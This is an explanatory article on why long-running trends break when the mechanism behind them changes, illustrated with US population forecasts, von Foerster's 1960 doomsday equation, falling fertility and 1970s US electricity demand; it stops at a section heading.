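# Long-running trends that broke when the process behind them changed

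## What a trend break is and what it takes to foresee one

A trend is a regular pattern of change in a measured quantity. Forecasters summarise it with a fitted curve, such as a fixed percentage change each year or a doubling every fixed number of months. One of the simplest ways to forecast is extrapolation, which means extending the curve past the last data point. People extrapolate population, electricity demand, the spread of disease, economic growth and the abilities of AI systems, and it often works. Sometimes, though, there is a trend break, in which the quantity leaves the earlier curve and does not come back.

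Every trend has a generating mechanism, meaning the causes that produce it, such as a physical scaling rule, a feedback loop or people's habits. The curve is easy to confuse with the mechanism because only the curve appears on the graph. One of the mottos at the head of *The Mysteries of Trend*, a 2010 essay by the econometrician Peter Phillips, is "No one understands trends. Everyone sees them in data." Phillips complains that analysts manufacture trend lines from the data and then treat them as discoveries. Anyone who talks of "current trends continuing" should say which line they mean and whether they fitted it to the last three points or the last ten. If a model approximates the mechanism badly, its forecasts carry the error forward, and the data drift further from the projection as the horizon lengthens.

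So an extrapolation rests on a premise that forecasters seldom state, namely that the mechanism will go on working as it has.

### What a break does to a forecast

A quantity has grown 7% a year for decades and now stands at 100. A forecaster extends the curve from today, the forecast origin, which is the date when a forecast is made and fixes what the forecaster could have known. Growth then drops to 2% and stays there. No single year looks catastrophic. In the first, the forecast is 107 and the actual figure is 102. But the ratio of forecast to actual grows by almost 5% a year, so the error after *n* years is (1.07/1.02)ⁿ − 1. The forecast is 27% too high after five years (140 against 110), 61% too high after ten (197 against 122), and 160% too high after twenty (387 against 149).

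A lasting change in the rate of growth or decline, like this one, is a slope change. A level shift is a one-time jump, after which the old rate resumes. If the quantity instead lost a fifth of its value once and then went back to growing 7% a year, the forecast would be 25% too high in both year five and year twenty. In a change of curvature, the growth rate starts to drift. For example, growth might fall from 7% by a quarter of a percentage point every year, reaching 2% only in the twentieth year.

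| What happens after the forecast | Forecast too high after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift: one fall of 20%, then 7% growth again | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Slope change: growth drops at once from 7% to 2% | 27% | 61% | 160% |
| Change of curvature: growth slips from 7% to 2% over 20 years | 4% | 14% | 65% |

At year five the level shift and the slope change have done nearly the same damage, and a forecaster who checked only the size of the miss could not tell them apart, although the futures they lead to are very different. The change of curvature has hardly shown up at all by then. (Curvature can also bend upwards. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the size of the quantity, so that the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date.)

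When the date of a possible break is known, separating a jump from a change of slope is fairly routine. *Systematic Review of Antimicrobial Drug Prescribing in Hospitals*, a review of attempts to change how hospitals prescribe these drugs, uses segmented regression. This method fits one slope to the months before a new policy, another to the months after, and a separate term for any sudden jump, or level shift, when the policy began. The slope change is the difference between the two slopes. Hospitals know when they introduced a policy, but most people watching a trend have no such date.

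### Noise, and changes in how a thing is measured

Real data also fluctuate. Suppose annual growth in the example has a standard deviation of five percentage points, so that 2% and 12% are both unremarkable years under the old trend. A first year at 2% is then only weak evidence of a break. The average of *n* years has a standard deviation of 5/√*n* points, so growth has to average 2% for four years before the shortfall reaches two standard deviations, a customary threshold for treating a departure as significant. By then the forecast is already 21% too high. The time between a break and its reliable detection is the detection delay. Formal statistical tests for breaks make this comparison more carefully, but they are limited by the same shortage of data points.

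Some noise does not average out. If each year's shock permanently changes the level of a series, the series wanders, and a stretch of wandering can look exactly like a trend that later breaks, even though the mechanism has not changed. Econometricians call this a stochastic trend, and Phillips warns that a line fitted through such data gives a misleading view of the trend's nature and direction. Even very long records can leave trend and cycle hard to tell apart. Phillips had this problem with 420,000 years of temperature and greenhouse-gas data from ice cores drilled at Vostok in Antarctica, just as economists do with a few decades of figures.

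Some trends break only because the method of counting changes. On 1 January 1993 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) widened the definition of AIDS that health departments used for counting cases, chiefly by adding everyone with HIV whose immune-cell count had fallen below a set level. Reported cases among adults and adolescents rose 111%, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993. The following March, CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* reported that cases meeting the old criteria had fallen by 2%. Much of the surge was backlog, as doctors had diagnosed 56% of the cases in earlier years. In the first nine months of 1994, CDC counted 63,101 cases, down from 88,075 in the same months of 1993 but still above the 36,333 of 1992. On a graph this appears as a level shift with a spike on top, which shows almost nothing about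 how fast the virus was spreading.

Going back to the old definition does not quite recover the old trend, either, because a change in measurement can hide real changes as well as create false ones. CDC cautioned that the 2% fall was imprecise, since some patients reported under the new criteria may also have developed one of the older qualifying illnesses, which then went unreported. Among children under 13, for whom the definition had not changed, cases rose by 24%, though from only 783 to 968.

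### Four ways a mechanism changes

Once noise and bookkeeping are out of the way, what remains is a change in the causes. Four kinds recur:

- A process reaches a limit. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing around 2004, when chips could not shed the extra heat.
- A new technology replaces the old. Sales of photographic film grew for decades, until digital cameras took the market in the 2000s.
- People or governments respond. An epidemic slows when frightened people stay at home.
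- A feedback loop opens or closes. While US house prices rose, borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance, so defaults stayed low and lenders lent more, which pushed prices up again, until prices stalled and the loop ran in reverse.

The kinds overlap (people staying at home out of fear is also a feedback loop), and they plausibly differ in how much warning they give. Engineers can often calculate a physical limit years ahead. A rival technology is usually on sale long before it noticeably affects the aggregate figures. A new law has an exact date, but only once legislators have settled it. Feedback loops may give the least warning of the four, because the data look best while the loop is still running in the favourable direction.

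### Six conditions for forecasting a break

Three Oxford economists have set out what foreseeing a break would actually require. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, are mainly concerned with what they call location shifts, in which the average around which a series moves changes to a new value. The fall from 7% to 2% is a location shift in the growth rate. They list six necessary conditions:

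1. The break is predictable, which depends on whether causes precede it.
2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
3. That information is available at the forecast origin.
4. The forecasting model embodies the information.
5. Forecasters have an operational method for selecting the right model.
6. The forecasts that result are accurate enough to be useful, and come with an accurate measure of their own uncertainty.

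They first apply the list to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, because they consider a physical case less controversial than most economic ones. The earthquake off Sumatra had a prior cause, the release of tension where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, so it was predictable in principle. But nobody had the relevant information at the time, and researchers showed only afterward that the stress in that region had been measurable. Once an earthquake has started a tsunami, however, instruments can measure the wave, and physical theory then gives the times and places of impact within fairly small intervals. Forecasters had been doing this in the Pacific for some years. The Indian Ocean had no such instruments, so the forecast failed at the third condition even though the physics was known.

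The financial crisis of 2007–09 is a much messier case. Some of its causes existed beforehand, including sub-prime lending, high leverage and growing unsecured credit, and information about them may have been available. Banks' massive off-balance-sheet loans came to light only later. Other causes were decisions that could have gone the other way. The authorities let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, for example, whereas Bear Stearns was merged into JPMorgan. Castle and colleagues conclude that in economics the combined difficulties leave very wide margins of error about whether a break will occur, when, in which direction and how large it will be.

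Whether a break is predictable also depends on the observer. When Captain Cook reached New Zealand in October 1769, a Maori on the shore could not have predicted his arrival and had no words for much of what was on board. An observer on the Moon with a good enough telescope could have forecast the landing, unless clouds blocked the view or the ship struck hidden rocks.

### Normal forces and break drivers

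Much of the difficulty comes from the fourth condition, and Castle and colleagues explain why by distinguishing information about normal forces from information about break drivers. Normal forces are the regular influences that a conventional model already contains. Break drivers change the relationship between those influences and the outcome, and may come from politics, law, technology, geology or war. In a model of how much money people in Britain want to hold, the normal forces are prices, incomes and the return people give up by holding money instead of other assets. The break driver was the Banking Act of 1984, which legalised interest on sight deposits, the kind that customers can withdraw on demand. People then wanted to hold a different amount of money at the same prices and incomes, so an economist could have modelled the normal forces perfectly and still missed the change.

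In their notation, *J* stands for the normal forces and *K* for the break drivers, and the expected outcome is *h*₀(*J*) + *h*₁(*K*). The *h*₁ term is zero nearly all the time and steps to a new value when a break occurs. If nothing known at the forecast origin helps predict *h*₁, a forecaster's best estimate of it is zero, and they will make the same forecast as someone who thinks a break is impossible. This makes it hard to judge forecasters by their forecasts, because a smooth extrapolation may come from ignorance of the break driver, from a considered view that it will not matter, or from never having thought about whether a break could happen.

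Some breaks happen without an outside driver. Castle and colleagues describe a bank whose net worth is less than 5% of its assets, with Lehman as a possible example. A fall of about 5% in the value of the assets bankrupts the bank, even if that fall is not much larger than usual. Because ordinary forces are enough to cause such a break, the forecaster has to know where the threshold lies. Limits on growth are often like this, so the breaks they cause are better candidates for foresight than most.

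People may also act on a forecast and prevent what it predicts. If a trustworthy forecaster announced a coming crash, governments would try to prevent it, and if they succeeded, the forecast would look wrong. Castle and colleagues compare this to having a car's brakes repaired and then avoiding an accident with an emergency stop. Nobody goes back to the garage to complain that the accident never happened. When a predicted break did not come, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have helped people prevent the break, so the historian has to find out what people did after the forecast was made.

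As of 2011, they knew of no clear-cut economic example of anyone forecasting a break before it occurred, and they wrote that whether breaks can be predicted from the information available when a forecast is made "remains unknown as yet".

### Whether, when and how much

"This cannot go on" is a forecast that a trend will break. It is often correct but nearly useless on its own, because it gives neither the date nor the size of the break. One can be easier to predict than the other. Castle and colleagues note that estimates of earthquake magnitude are improving, while the margin of error on timing is still wide. When AIDS was redefined, everyone involved knew the exact date in advance, but officials projected a 75% rise in reported cases and the actual rise was 111%.

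The 7% example shows how much error each kind of ignorance causes. A forecaster who knows that growth will fall to 2%, but expects the fall ten years too late, is 61% too high by year ten and stays 61% too high. One who has the date right but expects growth of 4% instead of 2% is 21% too high after ten years and 47% too high after twenty. One who expects an immediate fall to 2% when growth continues at 7% is 38% too low after ten years and 62% too low after twenty. This last mistake is a premature break forecast, which predicts that a trend will bend or stop when it actually continues. Premature break forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as missed breaks, because someone who predicts the end of a trend every year will eventually be right.

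For a historical case, the six conditions can be reduced to four questions. What was known about the mechanism at the forecast origin? Who knew it, and were they the people making the forecasts? What did the forecasters publish, with what date, size and margin of error? When did they recognise the break? They may have recognised it well after it appeared in the data. According to Castle, Doornik and Hendry's *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, one warning sign is a run of forecast errors that all fall on the same side and keep getting larger. This sign helps only if someone is tracking the errors and is willing to abandon the old curve.

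## Population forecasts from 1920 to 2026

Many errors in population forecasts can be examined because forecasters have published dated figures for more than a century and governments count people at regular intervals. A country's population changes only through births, deaths and migration, so when a forecast fails, researchers can usually find out which of them changed. Most of the failures over the last hundred years came from changes in births.

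### A ceiling for the United States

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted an S-shaped curve to the US census. This curve, the logistic, assumes that growth is proportional to the population *N*, but that the percentage rate falls steadily as *N* nears a ceiling *K*:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

While *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The population adds the most people per year when it reaches half the ceiling, and then the curve flattens. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst derived this curve in the nineteenth century, and according to Nautilus, Pearl and Reed rediscovered it without knowing of his work. Their fit put *r* at about 3.1% a year, the halfway point in 1914 and the ceiling at about 197 million people.

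*The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* records that Pearl and Reed calculated their curve in 1919 from the counts of 1790 to 1910, before the 1920 census results were available. Every census from 1920 on is therefore a fair test of the curve. The counts below come from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*, and the curve's values are calculated from Pearl and Reed's constants.

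| Year | Curve (millions) | Census (millions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | +3.5% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −1.8% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34% |

The curve forecast the population well for thirty years. It missed in 1940, after a decade in which the Depression had cut both births and immigration, but was back within 2% by 1950. Until then its errors were small, some too high and some too low. After 1950 the forecasts were consistently too low, by a growing amount, and in the late 1960s the population passed the curve's upper limit.

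The ceiling had always been the weakest part of the fit. The last count Pearl and Reed used, from 1910, came before the halfway point of their curve, so they had no data from the half in which growth slows. They inferred the ceiling from a slight decline in the percentage growth rate. When Texas A&M fitted a version of the same curve to the counts through 2000, it put the ceiling at 442.5 million, more than twice as high. An accurate forecast for a single date doesn't do much to show that the ceiling is right either. Verhulst used a logistic curve in 1840 to predict the US population of 1940 and was off by less than 1%, according to the Mathematical Association of America, but in Nautilus's judgment his estimates of the ceiling were no better than Pearl and Reed's. Pearl later put the limit for world population at 2 billion, a figure it had passed by 1930.

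Pearl's answer to this kind of failure was that if a country industrialised, a new logistic cycle with a higher ceiling could begin on top of the old one. The idea is sensible, but it makes the curve nearly impossible to refute, since any population above the forecast can count as the start of a new cycle.

### The baby boom

By the 1930s the leading American forecasters, Warren Thompson and P. K. Whelpton of the Scripps Foundation in Ohio, had a better method than the logistic curve. They divided the population by age and sex and projected each group forward using its own rates of birth, death and migration. Their method models, at least in outline, the processes that change a population, whereas the logistic curve models only the total. Demographers still use it, under the name cohort-component method.

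Thompson and Whelpton's method was better, but their forecasts were still too low. In 1933 President Hoover's Research Committee on Social Trends, for which they wrote on population, expected the country to reach between 145 and 190 million people during the century, probably nearer the lower figure. The population was 151 million in the 1950 census, passed 190 million in the mid-1960s, and reached 281 million in 2000. In 1947 Whelpton and two colleagues prepared new forecasts for the Census Bureau. Their medium series was still below 170 million in 1975, but the country had 179 million people by 1960 and about 216 million in 1975. Pearl and Reed's curve, which does not account for births, gives 172 million for 1975, slightly closer to the actual figure than the medium series.

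The forecasts went wrong because of one input, the fertility rate. American women had been having fewer children for over a century, and by the mid-1930s the average was only a little above two. Forecasters extended that decline or let it level off at a low rate. Then couples married younger, fewer women remained childless, and by the late 1950s fertility had risen above three and a half births per woman. A cohort-component model calculates the consequences of a fertility rate very well, but forecasters have to supply the rate, and in the 1930s they did so by extrapolating a curve. Castle and colleagues would say the forecasts failed at the fourth condition, because the model could represent a change in fertility but contained no information about what would cause one.

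Births were visibly rising well before 1947. It was reasonable then to think that couples were having the children they had put off during the Depression and the war, and that the rise would be temporary. It took most of the 1950s to tell that births had instead settled at a higher level, and by then that period was nearly over. *Demographic Headwinds* (Kearney and Pardue, 2026) describes the baby boom and its reversal as the prelude to today's sustained decline in the US birth rate. Forecasters missed the reversal too. The highest of the Census Bureau's 1967 series, which kept fertility near its boom level, projected more than 350 million people in 2000.

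### An equation that reaches infinity

In November 1960, while American fertility was still close to its peak, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) recounts their central claim, that human populations can grow faster than exponentially.

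They began from the simplest growth equation, d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, in which *a* is the percentage growth rate. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. Pearl and Reed's logistic makes *a* fall as *N* rises, because crowded creatures compete for food and space. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that this need not hold for creatures that communicate. People form coalitions, and in the limit the whole species plays as one player against nature. More people may then make a more effective coalition, so *a* should rise with *N*. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, makes the contrast with bacteria, which double every few hours in ideal conditions but cannot think up ways to improve them. (The economist Michael Kremer later built a model of technological progress on the same link.)

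In the simplest case *a* is proportional to *N*, so that *a* = *a*₀*N* and growth depends on the square of the population:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*²

The trick is to look at 1/*N* instead of *N*. By the chain rule,

d(1/*N*)/d*t* = −(1/*N*²) × d*N*/d*t* = −*a*₀

The right-hand side is a constant, so 1/*N* falls in a straight line. A straight line that slopes downward reaches zero at some definite date, *t*₀, and when 1/*N* is zero *N* is infinite. Solving for the population gives

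*N* = *C*/(*t*₀ − *t*), where *C* = 1/*a*₀

This is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling of the population takes half the time left until *t*₀, which in 1960 meant about 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time would fall to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

Von Foerster and his colleagues let the growth rate depend on a power of the population rather than assuming the square. This gives *N* = *C*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*, where *N* is the population, *t* is the year and *t*₀ is the date at which the population becomes infinite. They estimated all three constants from 24 published estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. The exponent *k* was 0.990, give or take 0.009, close to the value of 1 that corresponds to the square. *C* was 179 billion and *t*₀ was 2026.87, with a typical error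 of 7% between curve and data. The 0.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Cohen also pointed to the margin of error printed beside the date, five and a half years either way.

Putting the middle of each year into the published equation gives these totals, here beside the United Nations' estimates of the actual population:

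| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | −7% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | −10% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | −4% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | +14% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | +60% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | +263% |

For three decades the doomsday equation erred by being too cautious. There were more people in 1960, 1980 and 1990 than it allowed for.

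### The growth rate broke first

The growth rate of the world's population had been rising for centuries, and the paper's equation held only if it kept rising. The trend broke in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper's publication. The rate peaked at a little over 2% a year and then began to fall.

Population growth fell below the rate the equation required about two decades before the total fell below the curve. Around 1960 the population was growing faster than the equation required, so it was pulling ahead of the curve. The required rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, and the two met in the mid-1970s, when the real population was about 12% ahead. The lead then shrank. Between 1980 and 1990 the population grew by 1.8% a year, while the equation required 2.4%. The population fell below the curve at about the beginning of 1994. The historian MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance,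 says the equation began to falter around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead of schedule at the halfway mark in 1994. The difference between these accounts is smaller than the uncertainty in the population estimates.

So anyone who checked the forecast by comparing the actual population with the predicted one would have found that it still held 25 to 30 years after the mechanism changed. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two articles in *Science* from those years: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The second title was true of the total population, but the growth rate had by then been falling for about twenty years.

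The hyperbolic trend broke when fertility changed. The hyperbola needs a loop in which more people produce better technology and organisation, these keep more people alive, and the population grows faster still. For a long time, this happened mainly because death rates fell as people learned to grow more food, clean their water and treat infections, while birth rates stayed high. But the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and a death rate can't go below zero. In 1960 the world had about 35 births a year for every thousand people, so even with no deaths the population would have grown by only 3.5% a year. The equation requires faster growth than that from about 1999 onward, so to stay on the curve, birth rates would have had to keep rising even if nobody died.

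Anyone could have done that subtraction in 1960. It puts the latest plausible date for a break near the end of the century, about 25 years before doomsday. It doesn't show that the break would come almost at once, and from falling birth rates instead. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and about 2.2 by 2024. The improvements that kept children alive came with schooling, city life, paid work for women and reliable contraception, all of which tended to make families smaller. Past a certain point, more people and more technology no longer led to faster population growth.

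### What people knew in 1960

Demographers already had a theory that predicted this. Thompson had sketched the theory of the demographic transition in 1929, and Frank Notestein of Princeton gave it its best-known statement in 1945. Death rates fall first, so the population grows quickly. Birth rates fall later, as parents find that more children survive and that children cost more to raise, and growth slows. Western Europe had been through most of this transition before the Second World War. Japan's fertility roughly halved in the ten years after 1947, which showed that the fall in birth rates could be quick and could happen outside Europe.

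Under the six conditions, the information existed and was available at the forecast origin, but the theory did not predict when fertility would fall. In 1960 fertility had not yet fallen across most of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the United States, supposedly far along in its transition, was in the middle of a baby boom. Notestein's own projection for 2000 was about 3.3 billion, little more than half the actual figure, because death rates fell much faster than he had assumed. The best forecast of the period was probably the United Nations' 1958 medium projection of about 6.3 billion people in 2000. The doomsday equation gave 7.0 billion, and the actual total was about 6.2 billion. Forecasters who modelled births and deaths separately were more accurate than the doomsday equation at forty years, though for most of that time it would have been hard to see why their forecasts were preferable.

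Part of the equation's appeal was that past data seemed to converge on it. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that the error in 1960 was down to ten years. This record is impressive for a curve fitted to the past, but it has no bearing on how many children couples would want in 1970.

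It is hard to say what the authors believed. The subtitle of "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two thousand years. Time magazine listed further assumptions for its readers, including no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited food supply. The authors also made fun of their own curve by running it backward to find the date of a single "Adam", which came out as 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

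Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says it was tongue-in-cheek, meant to show how hopeless it is to assume an unchanging model and to urge people to act before finite resources forced them to. Rocha was responding to a 2026 article in *Science* by Javier Birchenall, which credits the paper's innovation and early successes but, in Rocha's view, misses the joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, has been through von Foerster's archive and is less sure. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. When *Science* forwarded a letter about the article, he mistook it for an attack and wrote a withering reply, which he had to rewrite in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke. *Science* printed the letters in *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond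 and colleagues, 1961).

Rocha's testimony fits the text of the paper best, though it recalls conversations that took place long after 1960. The last pages call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat that would hold the population steady, so the paper's authors presumably thought its growth could be changed. But they also wrote "with considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations. They seem to have meant that half of the extrapolation, and they were broadly right.

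Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that the "peoplo-stat", their proposed mechanism for controlling world population, would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. According to Mapping Ignorance, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. No world authority brought this about. Some governments, China's above all, forced birth rates down, but fertility also fell in places with no such policy. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had made no allowance for people deciding to have smaller families. The population has still kept growing, because people live longer and past growth left many adults of childbearing age.

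In November 1960 a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to von Foerster after reading about his doomsday forecast in *Time*. Hers is one of the few letters from the public in his files. She was pregnant in middle age and had two teenage daughters. She wrote that doctors offered only "half safe" birth control, so women had no real choice, and that if they could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". American regulators had approved the contraceptive pill that year. Her letter is a better account of what drives population growth than the paper in *Science*, and MacEachern reports that von Foerster wrote back agreeing with everything she said.

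### A second curve, with a peak in 2030

Most retrospectives published for the anniversary were relaxed in tone. Shendruk included the equation among about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world and concluded that such dates show what people feared but are of little use for predicting the future. The comparison is a little unfair to von Foerster, Mora and Amiot because their equation, unlike most such predictions, also gave intermediate values that anyone could check for the next thirty years. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the world's population as about 8.3 billion and reports that in dozens of countries the worry is now about too few births.

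The most serious attempt to defend the hyperbolic model is *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), in which the physicist Yakovenko refitted world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko plots 1/*N* against time, which shows a hyperbola as a straight line and needs no guess about the final date. No single line fits all of history, although the 1960 paper assumed one would. Growth was close to exponential until about 3000 BCE, then slightly faster than exponential, and around 1700 the pace roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko finds the fast hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a nearby date now put at 2030, only from about 1700 to 2000. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If that is right, the "two thousand years" of regularity behind the doomsday equation were really two different growth regimes.

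The refit also shows that the data only loosely determine the date of the singularity. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population figures up to 2000. Yakovenko reports that all three fitted tolerably, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Population must have departed from the unmodified curve well before 2000, because with Yakovenko's constants the curve gives about 8.5 billion people for that year, over 2 billion too many.

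Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak, using a formula from physics for two curves that approach each other and veer away without crossing. The population reaches 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062. The formula fits past data well, but as a forecast it repeats the old mistake of leaving out births and deaths. The United Nations' population estimate is already above the predicted maximum, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The predicted decline is a bigger problem, because losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years would require deaths to exceed births by about 75 million a year on average. There are now roughly 130 million births and a little over 60 million deaths a year, so even if births halved immediately, they would still about equal deaths. Yakovenko accepts that the peak may come a decade or two late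 and says this would not change the main findings. That is reasonable for a study of long-term human history, but it makes the forecast of little use for planning services such as schools.

### Waiting for fertility to stop falling

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" extended a rise in the population growth rate that was about to end. In recent decades demographers have more often made the opposite error of predicting a break too early. They have expected the fall in fertility to level off or reverse, but in many countries fertility has kept falling.

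There was respectable evidence that falling fertility could reverse. In a 2009 paper in *Nature*, Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari compared fertility with the Human Development Index, a UN score that combines income, education and life expectancy. In 1975, fertility was lower in more developed countries. By 2005, it fell with development only up to a score of about 0.86 to 0.9, and above that it rose slightly. They also followed individual countries over time and found that fertility had recovered in many of them after they passed that threshold. Japan, Canada and South Korea were exceptions. If the pattern was real, very low fertility would be a temporary stage for rich countries.

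A different explanation was available at the time. When women delay childbearing, the annual fertility rate falls for as long as the delay is lengthening, even if each woman ends up with as many children as before, and it recovers when the delay stops lengthening. Part of the upturn of the early 2000s was this one-time recovery, which gave little indication of where fertility would go next. The UN also changed the index's formula in 2010, and in 2014 Kenneth Harttgen and Sebastian Vollmer found that the reversal did not hold up under the new one.

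Fertility then fell in the countries that had seemed to lead the recovery. Between about 2010 and 2023, it dropped from nearly 2 births per woman to about 1.4 in Norway and Sweden, and from almost 1.9 to below 1.3 in Finland. These are among the most developed countries in the world, with generous parental leave and cheap childcare. Most demographers had not expected the decline, and they still argue about its causes.

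By 2026 the discussion had largely moved from when fertility would rebound to how much it matters if it doesn't. According to Nater (2026), in *Experts*, two-thirds of the world's people live in countries where fertility is below the replacement level of 2.1 births per woman. Nater reports a letter in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz reassess the alarm over low birth rates and argue that low fertility may bring economic benefits. Whether low fertility helps the economy is a separate question from whether it will last, but forecasters have sometimes confused the two, assuming that a rate of one birth per woman was so undesirable that something was bound to correct it.

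Official projections also reflected the hope that fertility would recover. For years the UN's medium projection had fertility in every country converge on a fixed level, at first 2.1 and later 1.85. From 2010 its demographers instead used a statistical model that estimated the future path of countries with very low fertility from places where fertility had fallen below two and then risen. This introduced a form of selection, because the model applied the experience of countries that had recovered to countries that hadn't.

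In the early 2010s South Korean women had about 1.2 to 1.3 children on average, and the UN expected a slow rise. Instead, fertility dropped below one in 2018 and reached 0.72 in 2023. At 1.4 births per woman, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, so there are about 44% as many grandchildren as grandparents. At 0.72 births, there are about 12% as many. Successive UN revisions lowered the starting point but kept projecting a rise, and the 2024 revision still projects that Korean fertility will rise through the rest of the century.

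The record for world population is more mixed. The UN's projection for 2100 rose from 10.1 billion in the 2010 revision to 11.2 billion in the 2017 revision, chiefly because fertility in parts of Africa was falling more slowly than expected. It then fell to 10.4 billion in 2022 and 10.2 billion in 2024. The 2024 revision projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko notes that this peak was the first key message of the 2024 report, whereas in 2022 it was the seventh and came with the caveat that the population would stay at that level until 2100. In 2001, Lutz, Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov had already put the chance that world population would stop growing before 2100 at about 85%. Forecasts of a break that give a direction, a deadline and a probability, as theirs did, are rare in this literature.

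In 2024 South Korea's fertility rate rose for the first time in nine years, from 0.72 to 0.75 children per woman. Couples who had postponed weddings during the pandemic were marrying, and a relatively large group of women born in the early 1990s had reached their thirties. This may be the start of the levelling-off that the UN has long projected, or another temporary rise like the one Whelpton thought was under way in 1947.

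## The 1970s: electricity demand, inflation and unemployment

American electricity consumption grew about 7% a year for most of the period after the Second World War, while prices declined, according to *Electric Utilities*, a federal study from the mid-1970s. At that rate, demand doubles every ten years. Growth was steady enough that a planner could plot demand on a logarithmic scale, extend the line with a ruler to estimate how much capacity the company would need in 1980, and subtract the construction time to find out when to order it.

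US electricity demand grew by an average of 9.8% a year from 1949 to 1959, and growth slowed in every later decade, according to the *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* (2012) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, shows that growth still averaged 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, but only 2.6% from 1973 to 1982. A forecast made in 1972 that assumed growth would continue at 7.1% would have been about 54% too high after ten years.

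### The loop behind the 7%

The trend came from a feedback loop. A power plant twice as large cost less than twice as much to build, and each new generation of plants burned less fuel per kilowatt-hour. As demand grew, utilities built bigger plants, which made power cheaper, so people bought air conditioners and electric heaters.

Engineers first ran out of ways to make power plants more efficient. The average American fossil-fuel plant turned about 32% of its fuel's heat into electricity in 1960 and hardly more in 1970. Hotter steam damaged the metal that contained it, alloys that could withstand it were expensive, and the largest units broke down more often. The historian Richard Hirsh later called this "technological stasis". Then the price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and high inflation and interest rates made new plants more expensive. In constant dollars, nuclear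 plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those finished in 1971. The real price of electricity had fallen for twenty years, but from 1970 to 1982 it rose by about 4% a year.

Customers responded to rising prices by using less electricity than they otherwise would have. The real price went from falling about 3% a year to rising about 4%, a swing of seven points. If each 1% increase in price cuts consumption by 0.4%, that swing takes nearly three points off annual growth in electricity use. Economic growth also slowed, from about 4% a year to about 2%, which takes off another two points if electricity use moves in step with the economy. Together these effects come to almost five points, close to the actual fall of four and a half. The close match is partly luck, because the 0.4 is an assumption and households need years to replace their appliances, but this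 rough calculation suggests that prices and slower economic growth can explain the slowdown without any unusual cause.

The loop could also run backwards. In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) described how large construction programmes drained the utilities' cash, so they raised prices. In his account, the higher prices slowed demand and left the utilities with too much capacity and worse credit, so they had to raise prices again.

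### Forecasts that fell every year

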